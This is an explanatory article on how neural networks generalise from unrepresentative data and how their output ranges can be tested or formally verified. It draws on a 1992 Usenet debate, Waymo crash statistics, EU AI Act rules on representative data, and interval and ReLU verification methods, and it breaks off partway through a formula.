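# How learned models generalise from unrepresentative data, and whether their outputs can be kept within guaranteed limits

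## The problem and a small network that shows it

A learned model, also called a function approximator, is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. The best-known kind is the neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which are the network's parameters, then adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. People use learned models when nobody can write down the function they want. For example, nobody can write a formula that turns the pixels of a handwritten letter into its name, but anyone can collect handwritten letters and label them.

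A model learns from a finite set of examples, and in use it receives inputs that the examples left out. Generalisation is its performance on those inputs. A poor output does little harm in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but one wild value from the controller of an aircraft or a furnace may cause a disaster, so engineers want some assurance in advance. They can try to collect examples that resemble every input the model will receive, or they can confine the inputs to a known region and try to show that none of them leads to an unsafe output. Researchers disagree about how much assurance either approach gives, and about how much it limits the model's capacity to adapt.

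In July and August 1992, several of them debated this on comp.ai.neural-nets, a discussion group on Usenet, a network of message boards that predates the web. Bill Armstrong of the University of Alberta raised most of the challenges. David DeMers of the University of California, San Diego, Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University, John Platt of Synaptics and Robert Lambert of the University of Strathclyde answered him. Between them they proposed four places to look for a guarantee. Armstrong also gave an example of a neural network, small enough to check on a pocket calculator, that passes every test on whole-number inputs but is badly wrong halfway between two of them.

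### Fitting a function to examples

Training works by reducing error. Suppose a model is the line y = ax + b, with parameters a and b, and there are three examples: input 0 with output 1, input 1 with output 3, and input 2 with output 5. With a and b both at 0, the line gives 0 everywhere. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between its outputs and the correct ones, is then (1 + 9 + 25)/3, or about 11.7. The training program calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. It settles at a = 2 and b = 1, where the error is zero. Programs train neural networks in much the same way, using a method called backpropagation to calculate the direction of each step. The error is calculated only from the examples, so a bad output between two examples has no effect on the parameters,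 which stop changing once the error reaches zero.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. *Training Data to Aluminium Appl* (Lindh, 1992) describes more than 25,000 records from a Swedish smelter that cluster around the average oven temperature, so the training distribution was roughly a bell curve. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. For one roll of a die, the support is the whole numbers from 1 to 6. A sample is representative if it comes from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Last year's smelter records are representative of next year's only if the smelter keeps running the same way.

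Interpolation is prediction on a new input inside the support, with training examples around it, such as working out 1 × 6 from 1 × 5 and 1 × 7. Extrapolation is prediction outside the support. Choy (1993), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, described to the newsgroup a network that learns the cosine of x for x between −π and π and is then given values outside that interval. Armstrong replied that the best one could hope for there was a constant output of −1, the value of the cosine at both ends of the interval. At x = 2π the cosine is 1, so that output would be wrong by 2, the full range of the cosine.

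Sources differ on where interpolation ends and extrapolation begins. DeMers (1992), in *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, counts anything inside the convex hull of the examples as interpolation. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples; for points on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, warns that predicting inside a large hole in the middle of the data may also amount to extrapolation. Armstrong's network goes wrong in a hole of this kind.

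An input region is a bounded set of inputs, often a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit, such as all x from 0 to 1. The output range is the set of all outputs that a model can give over an input region. For the line y = 2x + 1 over that region, the output range runs from 1 to 3. We can find this range by calculating y at the two ends of the region, because a line has no bends. This doesn't work in general for a neural network, whose graph has many bends, so its highest and lowest outputs can occur at any input in the region.

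### Why examples alone never fix the function

A set of correct examples can leave many functions possible. Suppose a function takes k inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2^k possible combinations of inputs, and a function assigns an output to each, so there are 2^(2^k) functions. N different correct examples fix N of these outputs and leave the other 2^k − N free. As DeMers told the group, 2^(2^k − N) functions therefore reproduce every example exactly.

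With k = 10 there are 1,024 possible inputs. If N = 500, the examples cover nearly half of them, which few real projects achieve. The outputs for the other 524 inputs are unknown, so 2^524, or about 5.5 × 10^157, functions fit the data perfectly. For any input outside the examples, exactly half of those functions give 0 and half give 1. The examples therefore give no reason to prefer either answer without an assumption about which functions are more plausible. Even with 1,023 examples, two functions fit, and they give different outputs for the remaining input. If the inputs are real numbers, uncountably many functions fit.

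Every method of learning relies on an assumption, whether or not its user notices. The usual one is that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. Sarle states that generalisation requires prior knowledge, and credits the point to the philosopher David Hume and its rigorous proof to the computer scientist David Wolpert.

In a small experiment that same summer, Mike Black, another member of the group, trained two kinds of model on the 1 and 2 times tables with 1 × 6 left out. For the missing product, a network trained by backpropagation gave an answer between 5 and 7. An adaptive logic network, which is a tree of AND and OR gates and was Armstrong's preferred design, gave about 35. Holmen (1992), in *Re: Neural Nets and Brains*, ran the logic-network software at home and got the answer for 1 × 7. Armstrong (1992), replying to Black in *Re: Neural Nets and Brains*, explained that logic networks do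 not interpolate but tend to repeat the output of some neighbouring example, and that the 35 probably came from the way the software encoded numbers. We know which answer is right from arithmetic, not from the training examples, since none of them included 1 × 6.

The extreme case is a model that makes no assumptions and only stores examples. Lambert (1992), in *Re: Correctness of NNs*, imagined a 12-megabyte look-up table holding a database of 100,000 handwritten characters. It would classify every character in the database correctly but be virtually useless on a new one. Two days earlier, Armstrong (1992), in *Re: Correctness of NNs*, had used a similar table to argue against testing itself. A table filled in with the right outputs for the test cases passes every test but is wrong everywhere else.

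Ordinary neural networks are continuous, which means that their outputs never jump. But a continuous function can pass through two examples and still swing arbitrarily fast and far between them, as Armstrong pointed out in a post of 17 August 1992. The next day Armstrong posted a network that does this.

### Armstrong's network

The network in Armstrong (1992), in *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, has one input x, two hidden units (units that sit between input and output) and one output. Each hidden unit uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

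H1 = 1/(1 + e^(40(x − 1/4)))

H2 = 1/(1 + e^(−40(x − 3/4)))

The output unit multiplies each of these by 40, adds them and subtracts 40:

f(x) = 40 × H1 + 40 × H2 − 40 = 40(H1 + H2 − 1)

H1 is close to 1 on the left and drops to 0 as x passes 1/4, while H2 is close to 0 on the left and climbs to 1 as x passes 3/4. Below 1/4 and above 3/4, one unit is on and the other is off, so they add up to about 1 and the output is about 0. Between 1/4 and 3/4, both are off and nothing cancels the −40.

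At x = 0 the exponent in H1 is −10, so H1 = 1/(1 + e^(−10)) = 0.9999546, while H2 is less than one trillionth. The output f(0) is therefore 40 × (0.9999546 − 1), or −0.0018. The formula is symmetrical about x = 1/2, so f(1) has the same value. At x = 1/2 both exponents are +10, each hidden unit gives 0.0000454, and the output is 40 × (0.0000908 − 1), or −39.996.

| x | H1 | H2 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
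| −1 | 1.00000 | 0.00000 | 0.0000 |
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00000 | −0.0018 |
| 1/4 | 0.50000 | 0.00000 | −20.0000 |
| 1/2 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | −39.9964 |
| 3/4 | 0.00000 | 0.50000 | −20.0000 |
| 1 | 0.00000 | 0.99995 | −0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.00000 | 1.00000 | 0.0000 |

Suppose the output should be within 0.002 of 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and the engineers train and test the network only on whole numbers. The network passes. Its largest errors are 0.0018, at x = 0 and x = 1, and by x = 2 the error is below 10^(−20), so testing a million more whole numbers would not reveal a failure. But at x = 1/2 the output is about 22,000 times larger than any value seen in testing. An excursion is an output like this one, far outside the values at nearby training or test points.

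Training would not repair the network, because Armstrong took its own values at the whole numbers as the right answers. The training error is therefore exactly zero, and backpropagation leaves the weights unchanged. The network does not look odd from outside either, since no weight is larger than 40 and the curve is smooth everywhere. Armstrong worried that a piece like this, a "neural net virus", could sit inside a much larger network and hardly change its behaviour except in one small part of the input space. DeMers doubted that training from ordinary starting weights could ever produce it, and called the example "completely absurd" in a post of 18 August 1992.

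By the convex-hull definition, the input 1/2 is interpolation, since it lies between 0 and 1. But if the training distribution can produce only whole numbers, 1/2 is outside its support, and the failure there may never matter because later inputs from the same distribution will be whole numbers too. If instead the real inputs include fractions and somebody rounded them before storing them, the sample was unrepresentative from the start. The test results are identical in both situations, so one has to know where the numbers came from to tell which applies.

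### Why a grid of tests cannot rule it out

With one input, testing more finely solves the problem. A sigmoid with an input weight of 40 has a slope of at most 40/4 = 10. Multiplying by an output weight of 40 gives at most 400 for each of the two hidden units, so a network of this shape with weights up to 40 has a slope of at most 800. This is an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the tests are a distance h apart, every input lies within h/2 of a test, and its output is within 400h of a tested one. With tests 1/400 apart, an untested output can therefore differ from the nearest tested one by at most 1. Four hundred tests would have exposed the excursion, and Armstrong grants that a fine enough grid assures safety as long as the weights have a limit.

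A full grid becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because d inputs with L levels each give L^d points. Three inputs at ten levels give a manageable 1,000, and Armstrong (1992), in *Re: Training Data to Aluminium Appl*, suggested sorting the smelter records into that many boxes. But Lindh's network had ten inputs, which at ten levels each make 10 billion boxes, and 25,000 records can occupy at most one box in 400,000. Armstrong's own example is ten inputs at 1,000 levels, or 10^30 points, which would take a computer running a billion tests a second about 30 trillion years to test. Images have even more possible inputs. A grid of 32 by 32 pixels, each black or white, allows 2^1024 different pictures, roughly 10^308.

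The slope limit also gets looser as networks grow. For the small network, the limit of 800 is only about twice the true maximum of 400. For a realistic network, Armstrong (1992), in *Re: Characterizing learnable functions*, expected that adding up weights in this way would give a "uselessly large bound". A larger bound requires a finer grid.

Random tests take less work, but they put no limit on how large a failure can be, which is what Armstrong wanted to know. They can also miss a failure entirely. The stretch where the output of Armstrong's network falls below −20 is half a unit long. If x is equally likely to take any value from −1,000 to 1,000, a random test has a 1 in 4,000 chance of landing in that stretch, and a thousand random tests all miss it about 78% of the time. Enough tests without a failure do show that failures are rare, provided later inputs come from the same distribution.

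### Four answers and three questions

Lambert (1992), in *Correctness of NNs*, had started the thread on 24 July by asking how anyone could prove a network correct without first determining every possible input. Armstrong agreed that the designer must at least specify a set that contains every input that can occur. By 12 August Armstrong was asking the group for any straightforward way to bound the values between test points.

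DeMers would rely on the data and on smoothness, since a network starts out smooth and training bends it to fit the examples, with more common kinds of input counting for more. Armstrong wanted proof that the output stays within limits over the whole input region. The proof would come from a design that, within each part of the region, makes the output only rise or only fall along each input, so that the values at tested points bound all the values between them. Platt (1992), in *Interpolation and neural networks*, proposed building the limit into the output by averaging stored values instead of adding them. Fahlman (1992), in *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, mentioned a blunter method, which is to clip any output that falls outside the range seen in training. Lambert thought a network should detect inputs outside the expected range and leave them unclassified.

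These answers differ on what happens when the examples do not represent the later inputs. A model might get gradually worse on those inputs, or it might behave as Armstrong's network does at 1/2. The answers also differ on what bounded inputs guarantee. Simple arithmetic on the weights proves that the output of Armstrong's network always stays between −40 and 40, but this is no use to someone who needs it to stay within 0.002 of zero. A tighter limit may also reduce the model's accuracy and its adaptability, meaning its capacity to fit new data or change its behaviour when conditions change. How large are those losses, and when is a tighter limit worth them?

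## The case for representative data and smooth models

DeMers granted that an engineer might need a guaranteed limit because a customer wants one in the contract. But DeMers wrote that a limit on the slope "can be pretty pessimistic" and that an estimate of the average error might serve better. In its strongest form, the advice is to choose a learner that prefers smooth functions, train it on a representative sample, and test it on further examples from the same distribution. The engineers then decide whether they can accept the measured error rate, without knowing in advance which outputs will be wrong.

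The quantity DeMers wanted to keep low is the squared error, averaged so that common inputs count for more:

average error = ∫ (f(x) − y(x))² p(x) dx

Here f(x) is the model's output, y(x) is the correct output and p(x) is the probability density of the input x. Suppose the correct output for Armstrong's network is 0 everywhere. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average error is about 720. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, the same dip adds 0.36 to the average. If x is always a whole number, the average is below 0.000004. By this measure, the same network can be very inaccurate or very accurate, depending on the inputs a user gives it.

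### Bias, variance and smoothness

DeMers explained generalisation through two sources of error, bias and variance, following a paper that Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat had published that January. Training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample, produces a set of outputs for any given input. Bias, as Sarle defines it, is the difference between the average of those outputs and the correct output. DeMers used the word more loosely, for how well a model fits its sample. Variance is how widely the outputs scatter around their average.

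Each output's error is its distance from the average output plus the average output's distance from the correct one. Squaring this sum and averaging over the samples gives the variance plus the square of the bias, because the cross term averages to zero. Random noise in the correct outputs adds a further amount that no model can remove. Suppose the correct output is 10 and three kinds of model each train on four samples:

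| Model | Outputs | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff | 6, 7, 7, 8 | −3 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Moderate | 7, 9, 9, 11 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flexible | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The flexible model is right on average and still does worst, because each sample pulls it somewhere else.

DeMers described an untrained neural network as stiff because its slopes are limited. Training lowers its bias but raises its variance. The slope limit for Armstrong's network shows how much bending an excursion needs. If no weight starts above 0.5, one hidden unit can add at most 0.5 × 0.5/4, or about 0.06, to the slope, whereas one unit in Armstrong's network can add 400. Training would have to make the weights about 80 times larger to reach that figure, and nothing drives that growth unless it reduces the error on the examples. DeMers concluded that networks generalise well because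 an assumption of smoothness is built into their structure, although only experiments can show how smooth a network remains after training.

The smoothness assumption also has to be true of the task. Sarle lists smoothness of the correct function among the necessary conditions for generalisation. Sarle's example of a function that no neural network can generalise is encryption, because a small change in the input scrambles the output. Another of Sarle's conditions is a large and representative sample. As a rule of thumb, Sarle suggests 30 training cases for every weight to avoid most overfitting, which is fitting the noise in a sample as well as the signal. Armstrong's network has seven adjustable numbers, so 210 cases would satisfy the rule, but if they were all whole numbers the dip would stay exactly where it is, because the rule concerns the number of cases and not where they lie.

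### Weight decay and the peaks it flattens

Training can also produce an excursion unintentionally. Fahlman described a training set whose outputs are all low except at two neighbouring points in the middle. After long training, a network with two hidden units can fit every point exactly, yet its output can rise far above the two raised points in the gap between them. The network can also fit the points with a flat plateau, which Fahlman thought the usual training methods were more likely to find. Adding points partway up each side forces a two-unit network to produce the excursion, but extra hidden units make a plateau possible again.

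Fahlman didn't regard the excursion as a mistake in itself. It is the right answer for someone who wants both an exact fit and a smooth curve, and smoothness can itself be a safety requirement, for example in an aircraft that must turn without snapping off its wings. For people who want the output to stay close to the training values, the first remedy on Fahlman's list was weight decay. This method changes what training minimises to

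average squared error on the examples + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ is a number that the designer picks. Every training step now also shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction, so a weight survives only if the examples keep pushing it back up.

In Armstrong's network, even a little weight decay makes training shrink the dip. Suppose the training examples are the whole numbers from −5 to 5, λ is 0.001, and training can only multiply the output weights and the final constant by some factor s, which multiplies the output by s everywhere. Shrinking s to zero would add 0.0000006 to the average squared error, whereas keeping s at 1 adds a penalty of 0.001 × (40² + 40²), or 3.2. The best value of s is about 0.0000002, which shrinks the dip from 40 to less than 0.00001.

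Armstrong doubted that anyone could control weight decay finely enough to reach every part of the input space. Fahlman replied on 20 August 1992, "You don't need fine control". He argued that even a huge spike between two training points would disappear, because weight decay drives the spike's output weight to zero if the spike doesn't help fit the data.

About three hours later Armstrong raised a different objection. Enough training points that force a peak will overwhelm the weight decay. The designer can strengthen it, but it will then wipe out genuine peaks that have too few points in the sample. The same calculation shows how. Suppose the dip to −40 is real, and a fraction q of the training examples lie near its bottom. The best s is now q/(q + 0.002). If a tenth of the examples lie in the dip, s is 0.98 and the network reproduces it almost fully, at −39. With one example in 1,000 there,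 the output is only about −13, and with one in 10,000 it is about −2. Collecting ten times as much data from the same distribution changes nothing, since q stays the same. (A full training run would adjust the other weights too, so its exact figures would differ.)

Fahlman's remark about fine control does not answer this objection. The closest his post comes is the advice that anyone who wants some excursions and not others had "better tell the net or the net designer about this". That is sensible, but someone must already know about the peak. DeMers's measure of error supplies another answer, which Armstrong anticipated, that the user may want to lose the rare peak. At one example in 10,000, flattening the dip adds only about 0.15 to the average squared error. This is a good trade-off when an error of 38 does limited harm, but a terrible one if the rare case is a furnace overheating.

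### What a test on held-out data proves

Smoothness makes good performance more likely, but the assurance comes from the test. Engineers set some examples aside, keep them away from training and from every design decision, and use them once at the end. Suppose they have n of these held-out examples, each an independent draw from the distribution that the model will face. The model gets some fraction of them wrong, and its true error rate may be higher. A bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how much higher:

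probability that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To prove the bound, let D be the expected number of errors in n tests minus the number observed. For any positive t, the probability that D reaches nε is at most the average of e^(tD) divided by e^(tnε). Because the tests are independent, that average is a product of n factors, each at most e^(t²/8). The probability is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

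With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, solving e^(−20,000ε²) = 0.05 gives a margin of ε = 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. A model that gets 200 of the 10,000 wrong, a measured rate of 2%, therefore has a true error rate below about 3.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

This formula does not include the number of inputs to the model or its smoothness. A set of 10,000 random tests therefore gives the same margin for a model with one input as for a model with a thousand, which is not true of a grid of tests. The bound also answers Armstrong's argument from the look-up table, because the table passes only if its maker has seen the test, and it would fail immediately on fresh examples. Reusing a test set is a milder form of the same mistake. If engineers try 100 models on the same 10,000 examples and keep the best one, the margin grows to about 1.9 percentage points.

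A bound on how often errors happen does not limit their size. Hoeffding's bound extends to the average squared error only if that error has a known maximum, and the margin grows with the maximum. For Armstrong's network, whose output might be 40 away from a correct value of 0, the squared error can reach 1,600 and the margin becomes 1,600 × 0.0122, or about 20. Proving a tighter output range makes a test on the same data more informative.

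When a test finds no failures, a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore put the rate below 0.03%. A common target for the most dangerous failures in airliners is one in a billion hours of flight. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand machines running day and night would need 342 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Testing must start again after any change to the model that might affect its failures.

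### A range for each prediction

Split conformal prediction gives a range for each individual output, which an error rate does not, and it works with any model. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a furnace, and its engineers have 999 held-out records, called the calibration set. They want ranges that contain the true temperature 99% of the time.

1. They run the trained model on all 999 records and note the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
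2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the error in position 0.99 × (999 + 1), which is position 990. Suppose it is 6 degrees.
4. For every new input, they report the model's output plus or minus 6 degrees.

The new record and the 999 old ones are 1,000 draws from the same distribution, so when all the errors are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. There is a 99% probability that it is among the 990 smallest, and whenever it is, the range contains the true temperature. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, although the range is wider.

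That 99% is an average over calibration sets. For any one set of 999 records, the real coverage typically lies within about 0.3 points of 99%. The 99% is also an average over inputs, so no individual input has its own guarantee. Suppose x in Armstrong's network is equally likely to fall anywhere from −100 to 100 and the correct output is 0. Only about 5 of the 999 calibration errors will come from inputs between 0 and 1, so the 990th smallest error will nearly always be below 0.002. At x = 1/2 the method then gives −40, plus or minus less than 0.002. The overall coverage is still above 99% because such inputs are rare. If the distribution changes, even the average coverage can fall below 99%, though statisticians can reweight the calibration errors if they know how the inputs have shifted.

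### Lambert's question about cars

Lambert ended a post of 27 July 1992 by asking whether it would be acceptable for neural networks to replace drivers if deaths fell but did not reach zero. The American company Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several cities, so there is some data relevant to the question. The crash figures cover the whole service, including remote staff who advise the car in unusual situations, rather than a learned model alone.

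The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. The human baseline was about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) broke down a Waymo record of similar length by type of crash. The latest and largest figures come from Waymo itself.

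| Source and driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, same miles | With injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Kusano and colleagues, 56.7 million, to January 2025 | With injury, between vehicles at intersections | – | – | 96% (87–99%) |
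| Waymo, 271.3 million, to June 2026 | With injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (about 79–85%) |
| Waymo, same miles | With serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (about 85–99%) |

The intervals in the Waymo rows are approximate. They were calculated by treating the human rate as exact and allowing only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. Based on the published rates, Waymo had about 182 crashes with injuries and 3 with serious injuries.

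Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes is more than twice as high as that of Teoh and colleagues, partly because Waymo corrects for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both baselines include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat them and still drive worse than a careful person. Empty cars also lower the injury count, since nobody inside can get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Counting only the driverless cars with people in them raised the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. The evidence for fewer injuries in these cities is strong, though the exact size of the reduction depends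 on the baseline.

These figures are averages, and the results vary a good deal by place and type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was about the same, but that estimate is based on just two Waymo crashes. They had only three crashes with cyclists, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher, too wide to show whether Waymo's rate was better or worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's longer record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 its baseline predicts. New conditions also need new data. *Data*, a 2026 news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, reports that the company paused its freeway service in May to fix how its cars handle construction sites. The crash rates above come from ordinary streets and would not have revealed that problem.

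The data on deaths, which Lambert asked about, are still thin. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so average drivers would have had about one in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be nearly three times the human one. It would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. The later record includes a death. In September 2025, according to *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical test of fatal crashes. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours, less than half a percent of the three billion hours the airliner target requires. Those 13.6 million hours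 also span many versions of the software.

Waymo answers yes to Lambert's question, citing modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The public has not always judged driverless cars by their average safety. Teoh and colleagues recall that one crash each was enough to damage public confidence and end the driverless programmes of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise, whose car dragged one. They also caution that crashing less often than people does not make a service "safe". In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary of the study, IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but considers the present reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Other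 companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

### A legal duty to use representative data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require representative data for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must look for gaps in the data and work out how to deal with them. The article sets no sample size or error rate, so it does not define how representative the data must be.

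The duty does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the duty to these dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. In general, a system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could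 therefore start selling a hiring system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and have no duty under Article 10 even if the applicants change.

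## The case for proving the output range over a bounded input region

A continuous function on a closed, bounded region always has a highest and a lowest value. A bounded region is finite in extent, and a closed region includes its own edges. If either condition fails, the function's value may have no limit. For example, 2x + 1 grows for ever if x can be any number, and 1/x grows for ever as a positive x shrinks towards 0 without reaching it. An ordinary neural network is continuous, and an input box is closed and bounded, so the network's outputs over that box are always bounded. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to prove that its search for a network's highest output must end.

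The fact gives no number, though, and an engineer needs one tight enough to use. Verification means proving, usually by computer, that a model has a stated property on every input in a region. The main weakness of testing on representative data is that an error rate measured on last year's inputs may not hold once their frequencies change. A successful proof avoids this weakness because it covers every input in the region, however rare.

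### Passing an interval through the network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) set out its rules in *Verified SHAP*. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The lower limit uses the opposite choices. A function that only rises, such as a sigmoid, needs evaluating only at the two limits. Repeating these steps for each layer gives limits on the output.

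For Armstrong's network with x between 0 and 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. H1 only falls as x rises, so it lies between its values at the two ends, about 0 and 0.99995.
2. H2 only rises, and it lies between the same two values.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 1.9999.
4. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 40 gives an output between −40 and 39.996.

The true range runs from −39.996 to −0.002. The computed lower limit is almost exact, but the upper limit is too high by 40. The calculation gets this upper limit by adding H1 at x = 0 to H2 at x = 1, but no single x gives both values. The interval for each hidden unit is right, but the method ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x.

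Splitting the region restores some of that connection. Between 0 and 1/2, H2 never rises above 0.00005, so the output lies between −39.998 and 0. The other half gives the same limits by symmetry, so they hold for the whole region. Splitting again into quarters gives limits of −39.998 and −0.0018, both within 0.002 of the true limits.

If a customer requires that the network's output never rise above 0.002, one split proves that it never does. If the output must also never fall below −0.002, no proof exists, because x = 1/2 is a counterexample where the output is below −0.002. A verification tool returns a proof, a counterexample or, when it runs out of time, no answer.

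Each pass costs only about as much as running the network a few times, however many inputs there are. The expense comes from splitting, since the boxes multiply as fast as the points in a grid of tests: cutting each of ten inputs into quarters makes more than a million. Good tools therefore choose carefully where to split. (A network built to be monotone, so that its output only rises or only falls along each input, would need no splitting at all, because its extremes lie at corners of the box.)

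### Working backwards from a bad output

Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, published an early form of this kind of proof in 1993, the year after the newsgroup debate. His method, validity-interval analysis, gives every unit an interval of possible values. The computer narrows these intervals by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. To prove a claim, the computer assumes the opposite and checks whether any interval becomes empty.

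Proof by contradiction can show that Armstrong's network always outputs less than 1 when x is between 0 and 1. An output of 1 or more would require H1 + H2 to be at least 1.025. Neither unit can exceed 0.99995, so each would have to be at least 0.02505. That requires x to be at most 0.34 for H1 and at least 0.66 for H2. No number satisfies both conditions, which proves the claim without the split that the forward pass needed.

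Thrun used the method to check if-then rules about trained networks, such as "if the inputs lie in this box, the network chooses class A". If the intervals stop shrinking before any of them is empty, the analysis is inconclusive, because the bad output may be possible or the intervals may be too loose to rule it out. Current tools still use backward reasoning. For example, CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly narrows an enclosure around the unsafe inputs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

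### Proofs from a limit on the slope

With a computed upper bound on a network's slope, testing a fine enough grid of inputs can prove limits on its output. Armstrong's network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 800, so if the tests are 1/800 apart, the output at any input between them is within 0.5 of the output at the nearest test. Covering the inputs from 0 to 1 takes 801 tests.

Armstrong had suggested to the newsgroup that buyers of neural networks should insist on such a limit. Thomas Breuel objected that limiting the slope was not enough, because in many cases the number of training examples needed to find a good approximation is provably too large. Armstrong called this an "excellent point" and added that sparse tests would require an extremely small limit. With tests only at 0 and 1, for example, the limit would have to be 1 or less to keep every output within 0.5 of a tested one.

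Depth makes the computed constant much worse. Suppose every layer has 50 units and every weight has size 0.1. If all the units in one layer change by 1, a unit in the next layer can change by up to 50 × 0.1 = 5, and after five layers the limit is 5^5 = 3,125. But if the weights have random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the factor is typically about 0.7 per layer, or about 0.2 after five. A calculation that uses only the sizes of the weights leaves out this cancellation, which is why Armstrong expected useless bounds.

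The bounds are tighter when the region is small. Between x = 0 and x = 0.1, interval propagation shows that both sigmoids in Armstrong's network are nearly flat, and the limit on the slope drops from 800 to about 4. A single test at x = 0.05 then guarantees that every output in that interval is within 0.2 of the output measured there.

### Exact answers for ReLU networks

Many later networks replace the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces, and this makes an exact answer possible. A network with three hidden units can reproduce Armstrong's dip:

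g(x) = −80 × ReLU(x) + 160 × ReLU(x − 1/2) − 80 × ReLU(x − 1)

The output is 0 at every whole number and −40 at x = 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, its true range is −40 to 0, while one pass of interval propagation gives bounds of −80 to 80.

Over that region the unit ReLU(x) is always on and the unit ReLU(x − 1) is always off. Only ReLU(x − 1/2) is undecided, so an exact method tries both states. If it is off, x is at most 1/2 and the output is −80x, which runs from 0 down to −40. If it is on, x is at least 1/2 and the output is 80x − 80, which runs from −40 up to 0. The exact output range is therefore −40 to 0.

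With n undecided units there are up to 2^n combinations of on and off. Each combination leaves a linear program, which means finding the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear limits, and computers solve linear programs quickly. To avoid going through every combination, a tool can give all of them to a mixed-integer solver at once. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four conditions describe its output h:

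h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × t, h ≤ z − l × (1 − t)

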